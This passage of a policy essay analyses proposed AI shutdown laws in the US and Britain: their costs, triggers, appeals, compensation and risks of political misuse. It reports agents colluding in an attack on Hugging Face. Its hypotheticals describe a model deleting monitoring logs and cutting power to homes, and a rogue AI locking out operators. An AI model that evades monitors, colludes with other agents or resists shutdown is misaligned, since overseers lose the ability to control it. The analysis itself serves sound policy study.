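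But suspending one developer's model may not delay any cures, since other laboratories would keep working on them. The objection is much stronger against halting all frontier training than against withdrawing one faulty product. Bostrom also found that a policy that responds to safety tests does better than any fixed delay, because it allows an earlier launch when the tests go well and delays the launch when they don't. A government can follow such a policy only if it has some power to stop a launch. Bostrom adds that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

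The work done during a pause matters as much as its length. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing between serving customers, developing more capable AI and safety research. A pause reduces total risk if the research done during it lowers the risk from future models by more than the risk the existing model poses in the meantime. Without safety research, a pause in development only prolongs people's exposure to the existing model.

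Gan's main scenario starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over 18 months of development at full speed. By the paper's formula, a 45-day pause at the beginning, with research computing moved to safety work, would lower that to about 65 per cent, and a 12-month pause would lower it to 15 per cent. A pause late in the 18 months would raise the risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that the safety research could make safer.

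Under the plan that meets Gan's monthly limit on risk with the smallest loss, delay means customers lose 4 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but about half of it over the first two. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. If the government had to allow for safety research being about 30 per cent less productive, the five-year loss would rise to 13 per cent, and customers would get no AI services for the first 30 months. The 75 per cent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement. The assumed productivity of safety research, on which all the other results depend, is also a judgement.

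Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if a dangerous technology already exists, further progress can lower the total risk by producing safeguards sooner or by making society rich enough to pay for them. An order that stopped the training of a safer model and left an older, riskier one in service could therefore increase the danger. The FRONTIER Act would allow such an order.

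### Would a shutdown work in time?

The break-even example assumed a 10 per cent chance of averting the harm, and much of the disagreement about shutdown laws is about that number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out three conditions for switching a system off. People have to recognise the danger in time, find and reach the parts of the system causing it, and stop those parts without creating a worse hazard. If the danger is real and the chances of meeting these conditions are 60, 50 and 33 per cent, a shutdown order would succeed about one time in ten.

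The second condition is easiest to meet when the system runs in known buildings. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly simple if AI systems are confined to data centres. Otherwise, officials would first have to identify the machines a rogue system was using, perhaps from its internet address.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did not meet the first two conditions. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. No minister could have known during the attack which company to send an order to, so Hugging Face's own defences worked faster than any legal power could have.

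Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases that remained after checks, nobody stopped the system. When a stop had been possible, cases of false information and economic harm mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to use it, while cases involving physical harm and AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. This suggests that a shutdown order would do little about runaway agents unless a shutdown duty came with it. A list of harmful incidents leaves out systems that someone stopped before they did any damage, so the 80 per cent figure is not a failure rate for shutdowns.

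A shutdown mechanism that works is still useless if nobody uses it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Passengers went by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside him, and he later died. An official with an ambiguous report about an AI model faces a much harder decision than those passengers did.

If a shutdown switch works only half the time, an order prevents half as much expected harm, but customers still lose the service. In the example of a large developer, raising an order's chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent would halve the break-even harm to $31 billion. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $200 billion emergency, that improvement would be worth $200 million a year, four times the assumed cost of maintaining the ability to shut down. Regular drills to improve reliability could be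 among the cheapest parts of a shutdown law.

An off switch that people wrongly trust could be worse than none. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a society that believed it could reverse nine-tenths of its adoption would begin using a dangerous technology after six years. If it could really reverse only half, it should have waited 18 years, so its mistaken belief would have led it to start 12 years too early.

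## Can a shutdown law be written so that it costs less?

Legislators can make a shutdown law cheaper in many ways, but nearly all of these ways slow officials down or reduce what they can shut down.

### When officials may act

If a law states precisely what triggers a shutdown, investors have less reason to fear arbitrary orders, because a company can tell how close it is to being shut down. But no list of triggers covers every danger. The current version of the FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, counts damage to property but not falls in share prices. If a model crashed the stock market without hurting anyone or stealing anything, the Secretary of Commerce might have no power to stop it.

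The AI Kill Switch Act is looser, because one of its triggers, a "loss-of-control scenario", arises whenever a model outside structured testing pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that ignored instructions and cancelled a bank's payments could set off this trigger even if the bank lost nothing.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, makes the opposite complaint. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, yet officials could "still only act on large events". A law could meet both complaints by setting a low threshold for small orders and a high one for large orders. The AI Kill Switch Act partly does this by requiring a proportionate response. The FRONTIER Act requires independent verifiers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks but does not require the Secretary to do so before issuing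 an emergency order. Adding that requirement would discourage careless orders, though a company might then use a hurried estimate to challenge a sound order in court.

Requiring an incident before a shutdown reduces false alarms, because officials have an event to point to, but it gives up the chance to prevent the first disaster. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident, although some of the incidents that qualify are only warnings, while the FRONTIER Act doesn't require one. The British "last-resort" clause, Sobel's *Amendment NC12* (2026), falls in between, because an AI system must already have helped to compromise a network, but the catastrophe need not have happened yet. Legislators could also let officials act before an incident, but only for a few days, long enough to test the model.

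Size thresholds answer the objection that these laws burden small companies, but they miss any small model that turns out to be dangerous. They make more sense for duties than for shutdown orders, because drills and paperwork weigh heavily on a start-up, whereas suspending a model with few customers does society little harm. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this logic, because its audit requirements depend on a developer's spending and revenue but its emergency power depends only on the computing used in training. The AI Kill Switch Act applies the same thresholds to duties and orders, and NC12 has no size threshold for data centres.

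### How much an order stops

Partial measures spare most customers and most of the developer's revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider requiring companies to have controls that can slow a model, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that legislators want such a graduated response. She expects some opposition, because the controls are expensive to build and existing systems may not have them.

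Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while a safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could forbid a developer to offer a model until it installs a filter that blocks requests for hacking code. NC12 provides only for shutting down an AI system or a whole data centre.

These measures work better against people who misuse a model than against a model that is itself the problem. Suspending an attacker's account may end an attack, at least until the attacker opens another, but halving the speed of a runaway agent only doubles the time it needs to do the same harm.

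Hospitals, utilities and other essential users have the most to lose from a shutdown order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and would require a company under an order to warn its users where practicable. The FRONTIER Act would allow, but not require, the Secretary to exempt essential users. NC12 does not mention essential users, so closing a data centre could cut off a hospital unconnected to the emergency.

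Exempting essential users from a shutdown can be dangerous, because a power station is one of the worst places to leave a faulty model running. Moving them to an older model is safer if that model does not have the same fault. Anthropic's customers could do this in June 2026, because Opus 4.8 stayed on sale.

Customers can also prepare for a shutdown themselves. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* by McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for one, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about continuity. Customers first have to know where they use AI. Bhargava says large companies don't always notice when a supplier switches on AI features in software they already have. Customers then need a tested substitute, a contract that specifies who may stop the system, and staff with the authority to do it.

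Suppose a hospital group would lose $1 million a day without its AI model, and a backup contract costs $2 million a year. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a 45-day shutdown order, the expected annual loss is $2.25 million, so the backup is worth buying. If the order would last only 18 days, the expected loss falls to $0.9 million, which is less than the backup costs. But a backup also protects the hospitals against ordinary breakdowns and a supplier's bankruptcy, so only part of its price is a cost of the law. British banks already have to plan for such failures. Since March 2025, regulators have required them to keep important services running within set limits of disruption.

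### How an order ends

An expiry date reassures investors who fear that a temporary order will become permanent, but the order may expire before the danger has passed. The U.S. Code limits certain emergency orders about power-plant fuel to the length of the emergency or 90 days, whichever is shorter, although the president can extend them. The FRONTIER Act has similar limits, but the AI Kill Switch Act and NC12 have none.

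Officials can make an expiry date a formality by repeatedly renewing the order. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American state of emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by requiring a new finding and publication for each renewal. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is stricter, because emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. NC12 would let Parliament debate a shutdown but not vote to end it.

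If a shutdown order states the conditions for lifting it, the developer has a goal to work towards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that believes it has met the conditions can apply to the Secretary, who must answer within 14 days. Since nobody can prove that a model will never deceive its users, useful conditions would name specific tests and the results required.

Independent review helps most when it is fast. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer ten days to request a hearing and the Secretary 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, but also chooses the hearing officer. A court can review a provisional order only after a final order follows. If the Secretary issued a mistaken provisional order and dropped it after 40 days, no court could review it, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional.

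The cost of a shutdown law also depends on what happens when officials miss a deadline. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 20104. Emergency authority*, which covers railways, officials have a reason to hurry because an order ends after 30 days if a requested review is unfinished, unless the Secretary of Transportation states in writing that the emergency continues. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's petition fails if the Secretary of Homeland Security doesn't answer it within five days, so officials have a reason to delay. However, a quick hearing raises the risk that a judge with little time to study the evidence will lift a justified order.

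### One power or several

Giving the shutdown power to a single official addresses companies' fear that they will satisfy one department and then face demands from another. Under the FRONTIER Act, if any other federal official, including the president, restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. The government would lose some flexibility in emergencies outside the bill's definition.

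Congress has been adding proposals since July. McEachran mentions the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, which would have a federal standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act of 24 September.

In Britain, the last-resort power would exist alongside the government's proposed vendor-related directions. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) shows that these directions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and that ministers would normally have to consult the vendor and give reasons. NC12 contains no such test for a shutdown, so if Parliament adopted both, the more drastic power would have weaker conditions.

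### Rehearsals

Drills make it more likely that a shutdown order will work and reveal which customers have no backup. NC12 would require regular emergency exercises. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to maintain the ability to shut down but does not mention drills, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires neither.

A drill should also cover the case in which normal controls fail. In the Washington Examiner, law professor Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen imagine a rogue AI that locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its servers. They use the scenario to argue that science fiction makes bad policy, but it also suggests a useful exercise in cutting the power or network connection without those passwords.

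Practising a shutdown need not cost much. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $5.7 million an hour, so a complete stop for an hour would be expensive. Shutting down 2 per cent of its servers for an hour would put about $114,000 of sales at risk, and less if other servers took over the work.

### Compensation for mistaken orders

Neither American bill would compensate a company for a mistaken order. NC12 would let the High Court award compensation, but only after ministers had taken enforcement action over an operator's duty to prepare for a shutdown. An operator that ministers suspected of an offence would therefore have a clear route to compensation, but one that had prepared properly and obeyed at once would not. The clause also contains nothing about the operator's customers or how much the court could award.

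Officials have a reason to order too many shutdowns, because they lose no money if a shutdown proves needless but may end their careers by missing an emergency. Requiring the government to pay compensation for needless shutdowns could make officials more careful, because they would also have to justify the expense.

Compensating developers for mistaken shutdowns would reduce the risk to investors. The developer with $50 billion in revenue faces a 5 per cent yearly chance of a 45-day order, which would also cause a lasting loss of customers worth 5 per cent of a year's revenue. Its expected loss is about 0.9 per cent of revenue a year. If four in five orders were false alarms, and the government repaid all the sales lost while those orders lasted, the expected loss would fall to about 0.4 per cent. Taxpayers would pay the difference, about $250 million a year on average. This only moves the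 loss from shareholders to taxpayers, so society gains only if officials make better decisions or investors build more.

Officials might instead hesitate when they should act. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is about to do $200 billion of damage, and a shutdown order would certainly stop it. The order prevents $20 billion of damage on average and costs $6.2 billion, so it is worth issuing. But the department has a 90 per cent chance of paying $6.2 billion for a false alarm, and it earns nothing if it prevents a disaster.

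In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that officials respond more to political consequences than to financial ones. A standing fund outside departments' budgets also pays most court awards against the US federal government. Unless a shutdown law changed this, compensation probably wouldn't make the Commerce Department much more careful or much more timid.

Compensation might also make developers less careful. Suppose a $20 million safety test would lower the yearly chance of a $6.2 billion loss by half a percentage point. The test would save the company $31 million on average, so the company would run it. If the government repaid 90 per cent of such losses, the test would save only $3.1 million, and the company would have no financial reason to run it. Similarly, Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro found in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that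 owners who expect full compensation build too much on land the government may need.

Paying only companies that were not at fault would reduce this problem, and British law has two models. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, an authority that suspends the sale of goods must compensate the owner if the goods broke no safety rule and the owner's neglect did not cause the suspension. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, an authority that closes a food business in an emergency must compensate the business for its losses unless the authority applies to a court within three days and the court agrees that there was a health risk.

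It would be harder to establish whether an AI model had been dangerous, because a successful shutdown order prevents the disaster that would have proved it. A court would have to ask whether the evidence at the time justified the order. Many mistaken orders would pass that test, so investors would get less protection than under full compensation.

Compensation may also encourage companies to report problems. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it destroys to control bird flu, partly so that they report sick flocks early. Some farms were paid for repeated outbreaks, and in December 2024 the department began requiring certain farms to pass a biosecurity audit to qualify for payment. An AI law could likewise pay only developers that had reported promptly and passed a recent safety audit.

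Without a compensation clause, an American developer could argue that the government had taken its property and that the Constitution requires "just compensation", but it would probably lose. Since *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court has usually weighed the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), it held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation.

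An older case is closer to a shutdown order. In 1942 the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. The Supreme Court ruled in *Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken over the mines. A developer ruined by a shutdown order might do better, but one that could still sell its other models would have a weak claim. Proving that the order was unlawful would not normally bring any money either, because the law on reviewing federal agencies' actions lets courts cancel an order but not award damages.

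British companies could not rely on existing law for compensation. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, ministers can make emergency regulations to confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". Parliament has also cancelled a right to payment retroactively, which is a clear example of the commitment problem. In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the Crown had to pay for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in Burma in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army. Parliament passed the law cancelling that right the next year.

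### One incident under three laws

Suppose an American developer serves its British customers from a data centre near London. On day 0 its staff discover that the model, in ordinary use, has been deleting entries from the logs used to monitor it and probing the networks of electricity companies. On day 4, agents running in that data centre disable an electricity company's control software and cut power to 300,000 homes for several hours. On day 20 the developer finishes a repaired version. The developer reports as late as each law allows, and ministers act as soon as they learn enough.

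| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | Day 4, after the blackout | Day 3, if the Secretary finds a catastrophe impending | Day 4, after the blackout |
| Who can appeal | Developer: to the Secretary by day 6, with an answer by day 11; to a federal appeals court by day 64 | Developer: hearing requested on day 3, decision by day 33; court only after a final order | Operator or developer, probably through judicial review; High Court remedy only after enforcement action |
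| When service returns | Whenever the Secretary allows it | By day 34 if the Secretary accepts the repair; otherwise by day 40, or day 130 after an unrenewed final order | Data centre: after a report and preventive measures, perhaps within days. Model: probably after day 20 |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the lowest trigger. Hiding actions from a monitor is enough to meet it, so the Secretary could lawfully act on day 0. But the developer has 15 days to report, so officials would probably learn of the problem from the blackout. The FRONTIER Act requires a report within 72 hours, which might prevent the blackout if the Secretary judged the danger large enough. Shortening the reporting deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act would make people safer at almost no cost to customers.

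Under NC12, the data centre operator could remove the model and reopen for everyone else without waiting for the repair. The minister would have to report to Parliament by day 11.

Suppose investigators discover on day 12 that a faulty update caused the blackout, and that the suspicious activity came from an employee's program. All three orders were mistakes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to rescind the order, and no court would normally review it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer could ask a court to review the order but would receive no compensation. A British operator that had complied fully would probably receive none either.

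### Political misuse

Some critics of emergency powers believe that no wording of a law can stop a government from misusing them. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who do not oppose a strong executive, argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that law does little to restrain leaders in a crisis and politics does more. If they are right, legal limits would not protect an unpopular AI company. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused, so suspending a model might win votes even if the evidence against the model was weak.

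In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared the emergency provisions in many countries' constitutions. Natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave leaders more emergency power. They suspected that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns states of emergency, which are much broader than an order to shut down one model.

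Misuse of a shutdown law can be expensive even if officials never issue an order. Suppose a minister privately threatens a developer that earns $50 billion a year in revenue, and the company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a 45-day halt that would cost it $6.2 billion. It would make sense for the company to offer a concession worth up to about $620 million to avoid the halt, such as hiring a minister's ally or dropping a lawsuit. If the company could rely on a court to lift an unjustified order within five days, that limit would fall to about $68 million. Fast review can therefore make threats less useful, but only if judges are willing to question claims about national security and the company dares to sue.

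Secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. In Hansard (2026), an MP worried about directions under Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A minister had agreed that Parliament could scrutinise even redacted directions, but then wrote that laying copies before Parliament was only the default and that other arrangements could apply when national security prevented it. Smith complains that Parliament had only one real chance to examine the government's later AI clause.

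This danger is a good reason to limit a shutdown power but a weaker reason to reject one, because officials who ignore legal limits would probably find another power to use, as the Commerce Department did in June.

Supporters of a shutdown power worry more that safeguards will make it useless. In the example, an official learns of the danger on day 3. If the official then needed a technical assessment, a hearing and a court's approval before acting, and each took three days, the order would come on day 12, eight days after the blackout. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this delay by putting the hearing and court review after the order. Some supporters also like that a court cannot quickly overturn a provisional order. But letting a judge hear the case within three days, while the order stayed in force, would reduce safety only slightly.

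A minister could also misuse a shutdown power by refusing to act against a politically favoured company. Limits on orders don't prevent this. American railway law addresses the problem by letting workers in imminent danger ask a court to make the Secretary of Transportation issue an emergency order if the Secretary has no reasonable basis for refusing. None of the AI proposals gives anyone a similar right.
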